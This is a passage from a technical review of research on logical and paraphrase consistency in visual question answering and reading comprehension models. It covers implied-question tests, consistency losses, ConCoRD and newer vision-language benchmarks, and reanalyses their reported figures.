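Step 1 uses a system that Demszky, Guu and Liang built for another purpose in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018). They found it hard to write rules for choosing small words such as prepositions. Their rule-based version wrote "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", while their neural version correctly wrote "on". On SQuAD, the neural version's sentence exactly matched one written by a person 53% of the time, compared with 45% for the rule-based version. Many of the other sentences were probably fine too, since an answer can often be stated well in more than one way.

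Step 3 can also produce ungrammatical questions, such as "The Mongol garrison families were earning money by the harvests of their which tenants?" An implied question may also have several right answers, which is harder to notice. "Zhenjin died in 1285" implies that "Zhenjin" is a correct answer to "Who died in 1285?", but if the passage named someone else who died that year, that name would also be correct.

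### Do the answers really follow?

Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether the implications were valid by showing crowd workers an original question and its answer without the image or passage. They told the workers to assume the answer was correct, then asked them a second question. Workers were supposed to decline if they didn't have enough information. If the implication is valid, the original question and answer should be enough to answer the second question.

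For each dataset, the test used 100 implied questions and 100 control questions, which were ordinary questions about the same image or passage. For example, after the question "How many zebras are there?" and the answer "4", the implied question was "Are there any zebras?" and the control was "Is this scene taken in the wild?" Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

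| | VQA, implied | VQA, control | SQuAD, implied | SQuAD, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 99% | 13% | 95% | 4% |
| Correct, of those answered | 97% | 77% | 97% | 50% |

Multiplying the two rows gives the share of questions that workers answered correctly, which was about 96% for the implied VQA questions and 92% for the implied SQuAD questions, compared with 10% and 2% for the controls. Other workers, who could see the image or passage, rated the implied questions almost as highly as the originals for grammar, naturalness and correctness of the answer.

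About 4% of the implied VQA questions and 8% of the implied SQuAD questions may be faulty. With samples of 100, the true shares could plausibly be as high as 10% and 15%. Even those shares would not explain why the models failed on 25% to 29% of implied questions.

### Results on VQA

Implication consistency is the share of implied questions that a model answers correctly, among those whose original question it answered correctly. The table covers Count, BAN and SAAA. SAAA is a simpler VQA model that Ribeiro and colleagues used as a baseline. The last column is an additional calculation, explained below.

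| Model | VQA accuracy | Equivalent | Necessary | Mutually exclusive | Average | "Yes" and "no" weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 61.5 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 72.7 | 62.6 |
| Count | 65.2 | 81.2 | 92.0 | 42.8 | 75.0 | 64.5 |
| BAN | 64.5 | 73.1 | 87.3 | 50.4 | 72.5 | 65.1 |

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are not necessarily more consistent, since BAN is 3 points more accurate than SAAA but slightly less consistent on average.

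The correct answer is "yes" for every equivalent and necessary question and "no" for every mutually exclusive question. Going by the coverage figures, "yes" is right for about 76% of the implied questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would match or beat the averages of all three models.

The content of the question had some effect on the models' answers, though. SAAA was right on about 83% of the questions whose answer is "yes" and wrong on 58% of the mutually exclusive ones, presumably because it answered "yes" to most of those it got wrong. If it had ignored the question, the two figures would be about the same rather than 25 points apart. When questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no" count equally, random guessing and always answering "yes" both score 50%, and the models score 63–65%. On this measure BAN comes first instead of last, and both of the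 more accurate models beat SAAA. With three models and such small differences, neither ranking is good evidence about how accuracy relates to consistency.

The results are also worse than those on ordinary yes/no questions, on which Jolly and Kapoor's BUTD scored 81%. Implied questions should be easier than ordinary ones, because their answers follow from an answer the model has already given correctly.

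### Worse than guessing on numbers

The models did worst on "n+1" questions, the mutually exclusive questions that add one to the correct number. All three had already given the correct number for the same picture, but SAAA answered 35.3% of these questions correctly, BAN 32.2%, and Count, despite its counting module, 22.4%. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would score 50%.

Ribeiro and colleagues think the training data is probably responsible. Numbers appear in 12.3% of VQA's answers but in only 0.3% of its questions, so a model is often trained to output "2" but rarely has to process it as part of a question. A counting module helps the model produce a number, but when the question contains a number, the model also has to compare it with its count.

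This explanation fits the scores. A model that ignored the "2" in "Are there 2 birds?" would treat it like "Are there birds?" and answer "yes", which is wrong every time in an n+1 question. A model that often does this should score well below 50%. But a general tendency to answer "yes" would also lower the scores, and the published results don't separate the two causes. Comparing answers to "Are there 2 birds?" and "Are there 9 birds?" for a picture of one bird could separate them. A model that ignores the number should answer "yes" about equally often to both.

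### Results on SQuAD

The scoring for SQuAD is lenient, since any overlap with the expected answer counts as consistent. BiDAF with ELMo, the version that answered "Kublai", uses pretrained word vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. R-Net and Mnemonic Reader are other reading comprehension models of the period.

| Model | F1 | Subject | Direct object | Adjective | Prepositional phrase | Average |
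|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.9 | 70.6 | 65.9 | 75.1 | 72.4 | 72.1 |
| R-Net | 79.5 | 68.5 | 67.0 | 74.7 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 81.3 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 81.5 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 75.8 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

Accuracy makes little difference to consistency here too. Mnemonic Reader's F1 is 3.6 points higher than BiDAF's, but its consistency is almost the same. These averages are harder to dismiss than the VQA ones, because a model can't score well by always giving the same answer when the answer is a span of text.

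All four models did worst on questions about direct objects. Ribeiro and colleagues report that only about 12% of SQuAD's training questions ask about the direct object, as in "Who did Hayk defeat?", while 53% ask about the subject. They suggest investigating this imbalance but don't offer it as an explanation. The gap between the two types of question is only 1.5 to 4.7 points, so a shortage of training examples can't account for much of the inconsistency.

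### Training on implied questions

To make models more consistent, Ribeiro and colleagues added an implied question to the training data for each original question the rules could handle, then retrained all seven models. They tested the retrained models on new questions generated by the same rules and on questions people had written.

For the second test, crowd workers saw a question and its answer, without the image or passage, and wrote a new question whose answer had to follow from that pair. This produced 3,277 questions for VQA, all with yes/no answers, and 1,027 for SQuAD. Some resembled the program's questions. Others used negation, comparisons such as "more" and "less", or numbers written as words, and some needed common sense. Given "What type of buses are these? Double decker", one worker wrote "Do the buses have 2 levels?"

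The table gives scores before and after retraining.

| Model | Rule-made questions | Worker-written questions | Accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 72.7 → 94.4 | 73.0 → 75.6 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Count | 75.0 → 94.1 | 73.8 → 77.3 | 65.2 → 64.8 |
| BAN | 72.4 → 95.0 | 72.3 → 77.9 | 64.5 → 64.6 |
| BiDAF | 72.1 → 79.1 | 68.2 → 70.9 | 77.9 → 76.4 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 72.9 → 81.2 | 70.7 → 70.6 | 81.3 → 80.7 |
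| R-Net | 70.9 → 79.8 | 66.5 → 68.1 | 79.5 → 79.5 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 72.2 → 81.5 | 68.7 → 73.9 | 81.5 → 81.3 |

Retraining lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points on VQA and 1.5 on SQuAD. It removed about four fifths of the VQA models' errors on rule-made questions, but only 10% to 20% on worker-written ones. The SQuAD models gained less on rule-made questions, and most of their gains on worker-written questions could be due to chance because there were so few questions.

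The worker-written VQA questions were not harder at the start, since each model's scores on the two sets were within about a point of each other before retraining. Afterwards, the scores were 17 to 19 points apart. This suggests that the models mostly learned how to handle the program's templates rather than that their answers should agree. For example, "Is there a bench in the picture?" comes from the rule for necessary questions, so questions of this form always have the answer "yes" in the added data, and a model can learn that without looking at the picture.

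Some of the gap may instead come from workers' questions that don't follow from the original answer. Ribeiro and colleagues report a validity check for the program's questions but not for the workers'. If many of the workers' questions are invalid, no training could bring scores near 95%.

In *IQ-VQA*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with BUTD, BAN and Pythia and found a similar gap. They used the same rules to make training questions, but had people write a much larger test set of 30,963 questions, with one of each of the three types for most original questions. They compared plain retraining with a version of Shah and colleagues' cycle in which the second network generates an implied question instead of a rephrasing.

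| Model | Rule-made: before | Plain retraining | Cycle | Human-written: before | Plain retraining | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 65.3 | 93.1 | 88.1 | 67.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| BAN | 69.0 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 66.6 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Pythia | 70.0 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 70.9 | 76.2 | 76.6 |

Scores on the human-written questions rose by 5 to 8 points, more than SAAA and Count gained on the earlier worker-written set. This may be because the writers had to keep to the program's three types, which made the test closer to the training. The cycle beat plain retraining by less than 0.4 points on human-written questions. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the cycle generalises better, but the advantage is too small to justify a second network.

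After cycle training, the models answered 97–98% of the rule-generated necessary questions correctly, but only 77–80% of the mutually exclusive ones. This gap is consistent with the models having learned that some templates always go with "yes". A mutually exclusive question such as "Is the couch orange?" has the same form as the equivalent question "Is the couch blue?", so a model can't tell the answer from the template alone.

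Goel and colleagues say scores are lower on human-written questions because the rules produce less varied questions than people do. Ribeiro and colleagues had already warned that added questions can't cover every implication or every way of wording it, and may introduce new biases.

### How this differs from a rephrasing test

A model that answers "1" to "How many birds?" can pass a rephrasing test by repeating "1", even if it ignores most of the new wording. Repeating "1" fails an implication test that asks "Are there any birds?", because the model has to track how the question has changed and adjust its answer to fit. An implication test can therefore detect models that Jia and Liang would call overly stable and that a rephrasing test would reward.

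Pythia shows both faults in one of Goel and colleagues' examples. It correctly answered "1" to "How many sailboats are there?", but answered "2" to all three rephrasings. It also answered "no" to "Is there 1 sailboat?", "yes" to "Are there 2 sailboats?" and "no" to "Are there any sailboats?" The last answer is wrong whether there is one sailboat or two. But its answers to the three rephrasings and the first two yes/no questions all fit a picture with two sailboats, so its correct answer to the original question may have been luck.

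Training models on implied questions helps them only a little with rephrased ones. When Goel and colleagues did this, accuracy on VQA-Rephrasings rose by 1.6 points for BUTD, 1.7 for BAN and 3.1 for Pythia, measured only on questions whose original wording the model answered correctly.

Implication consistency measures accuracy on implied questions after a correct answer, so a low score doesn't show that the first answer influenced the second. A model might get 73% of implied questions right whether or not it answered the original correctly. Reporting accuracy after both correct and incorrect original answers would show whether the model's answers are connected, but neither team does so.

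### Can newer models draw the inference?

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) comes closer to answering this question. It tests vision-language models on pictures of objects built from 10 to 15 colored blocks. One task is to count the blocks of each color. Another is to name the most common color or colors, which can be read from a correct set of counts.

Across 12 open-weight models, the colors a model named matched its own counts for only 21.6% of objects, compared with 2.4% expected by chance. The researchers then fine-tuned one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, on counting, which raised its share of completely correct counts from 3.0% to 68.6%. On the objects it had counted perfectly, it still named the right colors only 40.8% of the time when it answered from the pictures. When it was given its own counts as text instead, it named them correctly 99.4% of the time.

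The model could therefore draw the inference almost perfectly when it was given the counts. It failed because it answered each question about the picture separately, without using its earlier answers. The 2019 models also answered each question separately, which may have caused some of their contradictions, but nobody tested this by giving them their earlier answers.

Naming the exact set of most common colors is harder than answering yes or no, so these percentages aren't comparable with the 2019 ones. Commercial models from 2025 did better on pairs of equivalent questions about ordinary photographs. The scores in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* imply that when GPT-4.1 answered one question of a pair correctly, it also got the other right about 86% of the time, compared with about 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 80% for Claude 3.7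 Sonnet.

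## Do broader sets of related questions show the same fault, and can it be trained away?

Models also give contradictory answers to larger sets of related questions, whether a program or a person wrote the questions. Training on such sets can raise scores a lot on questions like those in the training set, but it has improved them little on questions that people write freely.

### Sets of questions about one fact

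Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, built ConVQA, a collection of question sets, each about a single fact in a picture. A model passes a set only if it answers every question correctly. This resembles CS(4), except that the questions in a set can have different correct answers.

A program generated the logic-based sets from Visual Genome, a collection of images annotated with objects, their properties and their positions. If a cup was white, for example, the program produced one question asking for its color and two yes/no questions, one asking whether it was white and the other whether it was black. The sets average 3.4 questions. Crowd workers removed wrong or unnatural questions from the main test, which covers 725 images.

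Human workers wrote the commonsense sets. They saw questions and answers from VQA v2.0 and were told to write new questions about the same fact without simply rewording the originals. For example, if a pizza is vegetarian, the answer to "Is there pepperoni on the pizza?" should be "no". A model has to know that pepperoni is meat, and rules about opposites don't provide that knowledge.

BUTD, trained as usual on VQA v2.0, answered 70.34% of the logic-based questions correctly but passed only 36.25% of the sets. It answered 60.03% of the commonsense questions correctly and passed 26.13% of the sets. In one picture, it correctly counted two people skiing but also counted two people snowboarding, when there were none.

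Those pass rates are close to what BUTD would achieve if its errors on the questions in a set were independent. With three or four questions per set, it would then pass 24% to 35% of the logic-based sets and 13% to 22% of the commonsense ones. The logic-based result is barely above that range, which may be because BUTD tends to answer "yes" and many of those sets contain both a "yes" question and a "no" question.

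### Training with a consistency teacher

To make BUTD more consistent, Ray and colleagues designed the Consistency Teacher Module, which writes extra training questions and decides which of the model's answers to learn from. It works in four steps:

1. A question generator takes an image with a question and its correct answer, such as "Who is on court? Man", and writes a related question, such as "Is tennis court empty?"
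2. The VQA model answers the new question.
3. A consistency checker compares the two question-answer pairs and labels them consistent, inconsistent or unrelated.
4. If the label is "consistent" and the VQA model's confidence is above 0.7, training treats the model's answer as correct. Otherwise it discards the question.

Shah and colleagues' cycle can correct a contradiction because it trains on the known answer, but the teacher module discards contradictions. In one example, the correct color of a curtain is brown, and the VQA model answers "yes" to "Is curtain white?" The checker flags the contradiction, but the model isn't trained on it because, as Ray and colleagues explain, an inconsistent label doesn't reveal the right answer. The model therefore trains mostly on answers it already gives with confidence.

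The checker also makes mistakes. It labels 90% of logic-based pairs correctly, but only 64% when the test includes commonsense pairs. Ray and colleagues therefore accept a label only when the checker's confidence exceeds 90%, which raises precision to 70%. In one case the checker accepted "Where is this photo? Street" as consistent with "Has he worn sneaker? Yes", although the two are unrelated.

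The table gives the percentage of sets in which the model answered every question correctly.

| Training after VQA v2.0 | Logic-based sets | Commonsense sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.25 | 26.13 |
| Commonsense questions | 34.54 | 26.39 |
| Both kinds | 54.68 | 24.70 |
| Both kinds, with the module | 54.60 | 25.94 |
| Both kinds and Visual Genome questions | 36.40 | 25.22 |
| The same, with the module | 51.41 | 27.49 |

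Ordinary fine-tuning on both kinds of question raised the logic-based score by 18 points and lowered the commonsense score by 1.4. The module added 1.2 points to the commonsense score in one comparison and 2.3 in the other, but the 1.2-point gain only brought the score back to 25.94%, slightly below its level before any fine-tuning.

Only the version with Visual Genome questions beat the untreated model by a noticeable margin, 1.36 points. If each of the 1,590 test images has one set, that is a net gain of about 22 sets. This gain could plausibly be chance if around 125 sets switched between pass and fail, and retraining could easily cause that many switches. The module had its largest effect on the logic-based sets, where adding Visual Genome questions removed the benefit of fine-tuning unless the module was used. Ray and colleagues don't explain why.

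### Questions entailed by a description of the scene

In *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) used Visual Genome's descriptions to generate 22 million questions about 113,000 images. Each question comes with a small program that represents its meaning. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program selects the tables, keeps the white one, finds the apple on it and looks up the apple's color. Hudson and Manning could compare these programs to work out which answers follow from others. For example, if a red apple is to the left of a white plate, then a red fruit is to the left of the plate, and the plate is to the right of the apple.

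The consistency score is a model's accuracy on the questions entailed by each of its correct answers, averaged over those correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM that sees only the question | 41.07 | 68.68 |
| BUTD | 49.74 | 78.71 |
| MAC, which answers in a series of steps | 54.06 | 81.59 |
| People | 89.3 | 98.4 |

BUTD and MAC got about one entailed question in five wrong, while people got one in 60 wrong. But a model given only the wording, without the pictures, still scored 68.68%, only 10 points below BUTD's 78.71%. Perhaps that model's correct answers were mostly about typical scenes, where the usual answers to related questions are also right.

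### Right about the conclusion, wrong about the details

In *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020) asked whether a model that answers a reasoning question correctly also recognizes the details that support the answer. For "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", one such detail is whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow. Trained workers wrote simpler sub-questions about such details for reasoning questions from VQA v2.0, producing the VQA-Introspect dataset of about 239,000 sub-questions. To check the sub-questions, other workers answered the main questions without seeing the picture. They got 89.3% right when given the sub-questions and their answers, compared with 52% when given only the main questions.

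Pythia answered 69.6% of the main questions correctly, but in 28% of those cases it got the sub-question wrong. Not all of these errors are contradictions, because the sub-questions are enough to reach the main answer but not always necessary. For example, a model might judge a banana ripe from its black spots and still get its main color wrong.

Selvaraju and colleagues also report Pythia's accuracy on sub-questions when it got the main question wrong, the comparison missing from the research on implied questions. The table gives accuracy on sub-questions, with the middle column calculated from their results. For the last column, they balanced the sub-questions so that a model can't gain by learning which answers are common.

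| Training | After a correct main answer | After a wrong main answer | After a correct main answer, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.7 | 57.6 | 75.7 |
| Fine-tuned on sub-questions | 76.2 | 64.3 | 74.6 |
| SQuINT | 76.8 | 64.8 | 75.8 |

Pythia scored 14 points higher on sub-questions when its main answer was right than when it was wrong, so the two answers were related. Part of this is because some pictures make both questions harder.

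SQuINT, their training method, pushes the model to look at the same part of the picture for both questions. Its loss is

$$L=\mathrm{MSE}(A_{\text{main}},A_{\text{sub}})+0.1\,\mathrm{BCE}_{\text{main}}+\mathrm{BCE}_{\text{sub}},$$

where the first term is the squared difference between the model's attention for the two questions. The other terms penalise wrong answers, and the model answers the main question using its attention for the sub-question. When Shah and colleagues tried a similar attention penalty on generated rephrasings, ordinary accuracy fell by more than a point. Here it fell by only 0.2, perhaps because people had written the sub-questions and they really did concern the same part of the picture.

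Consistency rose by 5 points, but when the main answer was wrong, accuracy on sub-questions rose by 7. The model therefore got better at sub-questions in general, and the link between its two answers became slightly weaker. The model gained almost nothing on the balanced sub-questions, which suggests it had mostly learned which answers were common.

### Adding "not", "and" and "or"

*VQA-LOL* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) negates and combines yes/no questions whose answers all the annotators agreed on. If there is beer in the fridge and the man is barefoot, the answer to "Is there beer and is the man not wearing shoes?" is "yes". One of its two test sets combines only questions from VQA v2.0. The other adds questions made from COCO's captions and lists of objects, including some about absent objects similar to one in the picture, such as a wine glass where there is a bottle.

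LXMERT, a pretrained vision-language transformer, answered 86.65% of ordinary yes/no questions correctly. On the combined questions it did no better than guessing.

| Model | Additional training questions | Ordinary yes/no | Combined VQA questions | Combined with COCO questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | None | 86.65 | 50.79 | 50.51 |
| LXMERT | Combined VQA | 85.32 | 85.03 | 80.85 |
| LXMERT | Both kinds | 84.83 | 70.28 | 85.17 |
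| LOL | Both kinds | 84.87 | 81.07 | 87.54 |
| LOL with Fréchet loss | Both kinds | 84.75 | 82.39 | 87.80 |

LXMERT usually answered the parts of a combined question correctly. Its score on combined VQA questions rose from 50.79% to 86.38% when Gokhale and colleagues split each question correctly, had LXMERT answer the parts, and combined the answers by the rules of logic. Larger-scale pretraining was a poor substitute for training on combined questions. Li and colleagues tested eight versions of pretrained models such as UNITER without that training, and none scored above 62% on either set.

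LOL adds parts to LXMERT that identify the type of question and the connectives in it. The Fréchet loss then checks the combined answer against the answers to the parts. If the model gives the parts probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being true, the probability that both are true must satisfy

$$\max(0,\ p_1+p_2-1)\ \le\ p(\text{both})\ \le\ \min(p_1,p_2).$$

The loss rounds the midpoint of this range to 0 or 1 and penalises the squared distance between the model's probability and that target. With $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.8$, the range is 0.7 to 0.8, so the target is 1. If the model gives the combined question a probability of 0.4, the penalty is $(0.4-1)^2=0.36$. This loss added 1.3 points on one set and 0.3 on the other. Most of the improvement came from the training questions.

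The models generalized poorly to questions with more connectives. Gokhale and colleagues trained LOL on questions with at most one connective, then tested it on questions with several, such as "and" together with "not". Accuracy on combined VQA questions was 84.60% with one connective and 66.03% with several. A model that had learned what "and" and "not" mean should lose less accuracy.

Some of the test questions would puzzle people too. Gokhale and colleagues note that a person might answer "Did you eat the pizza and did you like it?" with "Yes, but I did not like it", although the logically correct answer is "no".

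### Teaching text models about opposites

Reading comprehension models have the same trouble with reversed meanings. Jang and colleagues tested models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. The smaller version of BERT changed its answer after 20.5% of rewordings that kept the meaning, and kept its answer after 87.2% of edits that reversed the meaning. The larger RoBERTa did better on both, at 10.2% and 40.8%, but still failed far more often on reversals.

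Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, trained RoBERTa on two types of automatically generated questions. Symmetric questions reverse the original by swapping in an antonym or adding "not". For example, if the sun would appear larger from Mercury than from Earth, changing "larger" to "smaller" in the question changes the answer from Mercury to Earth. Transitive questions combine two causal links. For example, if a tsunami makes wood wetter and wetter wood weathers more, then a tsunami increases weathering.

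They also added a consistency loss. For a symmetric pair, it is

$$L_{\text{sym}}=\left|\log p(a\mid q)-\log p(a'\mid q')\right|,$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the correct answers to the original question $q$ and its opposite $q'$. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give a loss of 1.10. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.1 give no loss at all, so the ordinary answer loss still has to make the answers correct. For a chain, the loss compares the product of the probabilities for the two links with the probability for the joined question. As in the cycle, the consistency loss starts late.

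The next table gives the percentage of examples that violate symmetry or transitivity. The last column gives accuracy for WIQA and QuaRel and F1 for HotpotQA, first before training, then with the added questions, then with both.

| Dataset | Violations: before | Added questions | Questions and loss | Accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIQA (cause and effect) | 12.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 77.5 → 78.3 → 78.5 |
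| QuaRel (multiple choice) | 19.2 | 13.3 | 10.3 | 80.0 → 84.7 → 85.0 |
| HotpotQA (comparing two things) | 65.2 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 75.5 → 78.0 → 76.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the added questions, and on HotpotQA the loss made both results slightly worse. Without the added questions, RoBERTa often gave the same answer to a HotpotQA question and its opposite, as if "not" were missing. WIQA's training data has thousands of such pairs and HotpotQA's has none, which probably explains why the model started with far fewer violations on WIQA.

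Adding rephrasings instead, made by swapping in synonyms, left violations on WIQA at 12.3%. This supports the distinction between rephrasing and implication tests, since training the model to keep an answer didn't teach it when to change one. On QuaRel, though, adding synonym rephrasings cut violations from 19.2% to 14.5%. The questions used to measure violations were made by the same rules as the training questions, so the large drop on HotpotQA has the same weakness as the 94–95% scores in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment on implied questions.

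### Penalising contradictions in VQA

*Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* describes a loss for pairs in which one answer implies another. If the horse is white, for instance, it isn't brown. Let $\pi_1$ be the probability that the model gives to the first statement and $\pi_2$ the probability it gives to the statement that follows from it. The loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}}=-(1-\pi_2)\log(1-\pi_1)-\pi_1\log\pi_2 .$$

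A model that gives "white" a probability of 0.9 and "not brown" only 0.2 has a loss of 3.29. Raising the second probability to 0.95 cuts the loss to 0.16.

Using this loss requires knowing which answers imply which, so the researchers labelled 2,000 pairs from VQA-Introspect by hand and trained a BERT model to label the rest, which it did with 79% accuracy. With the loss, LXMERT's consistency on VQA-Introspect rose from 76.24% to 78.75%, and its accuracy from 75.10% to 75.17%. On a set of retinal images whose logical relations were already known, another model's consistency rose by 5.8 points and its accuracy by 2.4.

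The researchers also counted contradictory pairs on VQA-Introspect and found that training fixed 4,553 of 5,771 and introduced 1,562 new ones, which would cut the total by about half. But consistency rose only from 76.24% to 78.75%, which corresponds to a cut of about a tenth. The counts may come from a different setting of the loss, but the researchers don't explain the difference.

Consistency can't be the only goal, as a simple comparison shows. The researchers flipped LXMERT's answer to the second question in every pair that looked contradictory, without retraining the model. Consistency rose to 87.56%, well above the trained model's, but accuracy fell to 65.82%. When two answers contradict each other, one must be wrong, and flipping the correct one makes both wrong.

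### Correcting the answers afterwards

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, leave the VQA model unchanged and correct its answers as a group. Their method, ConCoRD, takes the model's two most likely answers to each question and turns every question-answer pair into a statement. A separate inference model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares the statements. A solver then searches for the combination of answers with the highest score,

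$$\prod_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\ \times\prod_{\text{broken relations}}(1-r),$$

where $p_i$ is the VQA model's probability for the chosen answer to question $i$, and $r$ is the inference model's confidence in a relation that the combination breaks.

Suppose a model gives "black" a probability of 0.55 and "brown" 0.45 for the color of a horse, and answers "yes" to "Is the horse brown?" with a probability of 0.9. The inference model gives a 95% probability that "black" and "yes" contradict each other. Without ConCoRD's tuning weights, "black" with "yes" scores $1.22\times 9\times 0.05=0.55$, and "brown" with "yes" scores $0.82\times 9=7.4$. ConCoRD therefore changes the color to brown. If the horse is actually black, only the "yes" was wrong before the change, and now both answers are.

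On ConVQA's logic-based test questions, ConCoRD raised the share of sets that LXMERT got entirely right from 36.0% to 40.9%, and the share for ViLT, another vision-language model, from 48.9% to 54.8%. Accuracy also improved, by 5 points for LXMERT and 2 for ViLT. If ConCoRD had always picked the correct answer when that answer was among the model's top two, the shares of entirely correct sets would have reached 57.2% and 69.0%, so it achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

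Fine-tuning gave BUTD a larger gain on these sets, but BUTD could learn the program's templates. ConCoRD's VQA models never trained on ConVQA, so their smaller gains are better evidence of improved consistency. However, ConCoRD needs either several related questions about a picture at once or an outside statement to check an answer against, so it can't help with a single question when no such statement is available.

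### Logical consistency in newer models

Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, tested 11 open vision-language models by asking the same thing in two formats. A model first chose one of several options for a picture. It then answered a separate yes/no question about each option, and should have accepted only the one it chose. For option $k$, the score from the yes/no questions is

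$$J_k=\sqrt{P(\text{yes to }k)\times\min_{i\ne k}\,[1-P(\text{yes to }i)]}.$$

If a model accepts the right option with probability 0.95 but also accepts a wrong one with probability 0.8, $J_k$ is only $\sqrt{0.95\times 0.2}=0.44$.

On a negation benchmark with COCO images, InternVL-3.0 chose the right option 93.19% of the time, but its accuracy based on the yes/no questions was 54.13%. The older LLaVA-1.5 scored 62.06% and 46.75%, so InternVL's lead shrank from 31 points on choosing to 7 on the yes/no questions. Choosing is easier in one respect, since a model only has to rank the right option first, even if it would accept others. Still, only one option is correct, so a model that accepts two contradicts itself.

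Negation also remains hard outside multiple-choice captions. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used language models to negate 7,379 questions from existing VQA datasets. Twenty vision-language models did much worse on the negated versions than on the originals. As model size increased, scores first fell and then rose.

*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* trains a model, ConVLM, with a reward for consistent answers. On pairs of equivalent questions, such as whether a batter has hit the ball and which way the ball is flying, the 7-billion-parameter version got both right 66.83% of the time, 21 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its answers were consistent, meaning both right or both wrong, on 73.36% of pairs, 11 points more than Claude.

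Much of that lead comes from ConVLM's higher accuracy. The two scores imply that ConVLM answered about 80% of individual questions correctly, so its answers would be consistent on 68% of pairs even if its errors were independent. For Claude, with about 65% accuracy, the figure is 54%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance consistency, is almost the same for the two models, at 0.16 and 0.17, so ConVLM's answers within a pair are no more closely related than Claude's.

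### Do the gains reach questions that people write?

How much training helps on human-written questions depends on how far those questions depart from the program's templates. In the two earlier studies of implied questions, VQA models gained about 3 to 8 points on human-written questions, and gained most where the writers kept to the program's question types. Ray and colleagues told writers to avoid simple rewording and to draw on common sense, and training brought an 18-point gain on generated sets but none on the questions these writers produced.

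Human-written training data hasn't solved the problem either. Fine-tuning BUTD on the commonsense questions alone raised its score on new commonsense sets by 0.26 points, though the roughly 5,500 questions may have been too few. Training on VQA-Introspect's roughly 167,000 human-written sub-questions raised consistency, but the gain disappeared on the balanced test.

ConVLM's results don't settle whether the fault can be trained away, because its training and test pairs were made in similar ways. GPT-4.1 wrote the training pairs from images, captions and lists of objects. A vision-language model wrote most of the test pairs from the same kinds of information, and people then corrected or removed the faulty ones. The researchers also tested ConVLM on two outside benchmarks, but neither measures whether answers to related questions agree.

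ConVQA's commonsense sets would be a useful test for both ConVLM and ConCoRD. People wrote those questions without templates, and Mitchell and colleagues report VQA results only for the logic-based sets. ConCoRD's inference model would need to infer, for example, that a vegetarian pizza has no pepperoni.

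## Do vision-language models still change their answers?

Vision-language models still change some answers when only the wording of a question changes. On VQA-Rephrasings, the first pretrained models did so less often than the 2019 VQA models. Researchers have mostly used other tests for later models, with rephrasings written by a language model. In several of these tests, models changed their answers for 8% to 33% of questions, sometimes with almost no change in average accuracy.

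### Pretrained models on the human rephrasings

UNITER, a 2020 transformer, was trained on about 9.6 million image-text pairs, according to *MLP Architectures for Vision-and-Language Modeling* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2021). Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on the VQA v2.0 training questions and tested it on VQA-Rephrasings. The 12-layer UNITER-base scored 64.56%, and the 24-layer UNITER-large scored 67.64%. They compared these scores with the best earlier result, 56.59% for BAN with cycle training. The comparison suggests gains of about 8 and 11 points.

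Those gains are overstated because the scores cover different questions. The 56.59% is BAN's accuracy on the rephrasings alone, while Li and colleagues list 162,000 test questions, the size of the full set including the original wordings. BAN's accuracy averaged over all four wordings was 58.9%, so the gains are about 5.7 and 8.7 points.

The consensus scores support this reading. CS(1) always covers all four wordings, and it is higher than ordinary accuracy because it is marked leniently. The difference is 6.7 to 6.8 points for the UNITER models. For BAN, the difference is 6.9 points if BAN's accuracy figure covers all four wordings, but 9.2 if that figure covers only the rephrasings.

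The consensus scores also show how often a model got some wordings of a question right and others wrong. With four wordings, the share of such questions is

$$4\,CS(1)-6\,CS(2)+4\,CS(3)-2\,CS(4).$$

The model's answer must have changed on each of these questions. Their share is a minimum for answer flips because it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. The last column of the table gives this share as a percentage of all questions.

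| Model | Accuracy, all wordings | CS(1) | CS(4) | Right in some wordings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAN, cycle training (2019) | 58.9 | 65.77 | 48.18 | 32.1 |
| UNITER-base | 64.56 | 71.29 | 56.31 | 26.8 |
| UNITER-base with MANGO | 65.80 | 72.66 | 58.95 | 24.2 |
| UNITER-large | 67.64 | 74.44 | 60.86 | 23.9 |
| UNITER-large with MANGO | 68.33 | 75.20 | 62.58 | 21.9 |

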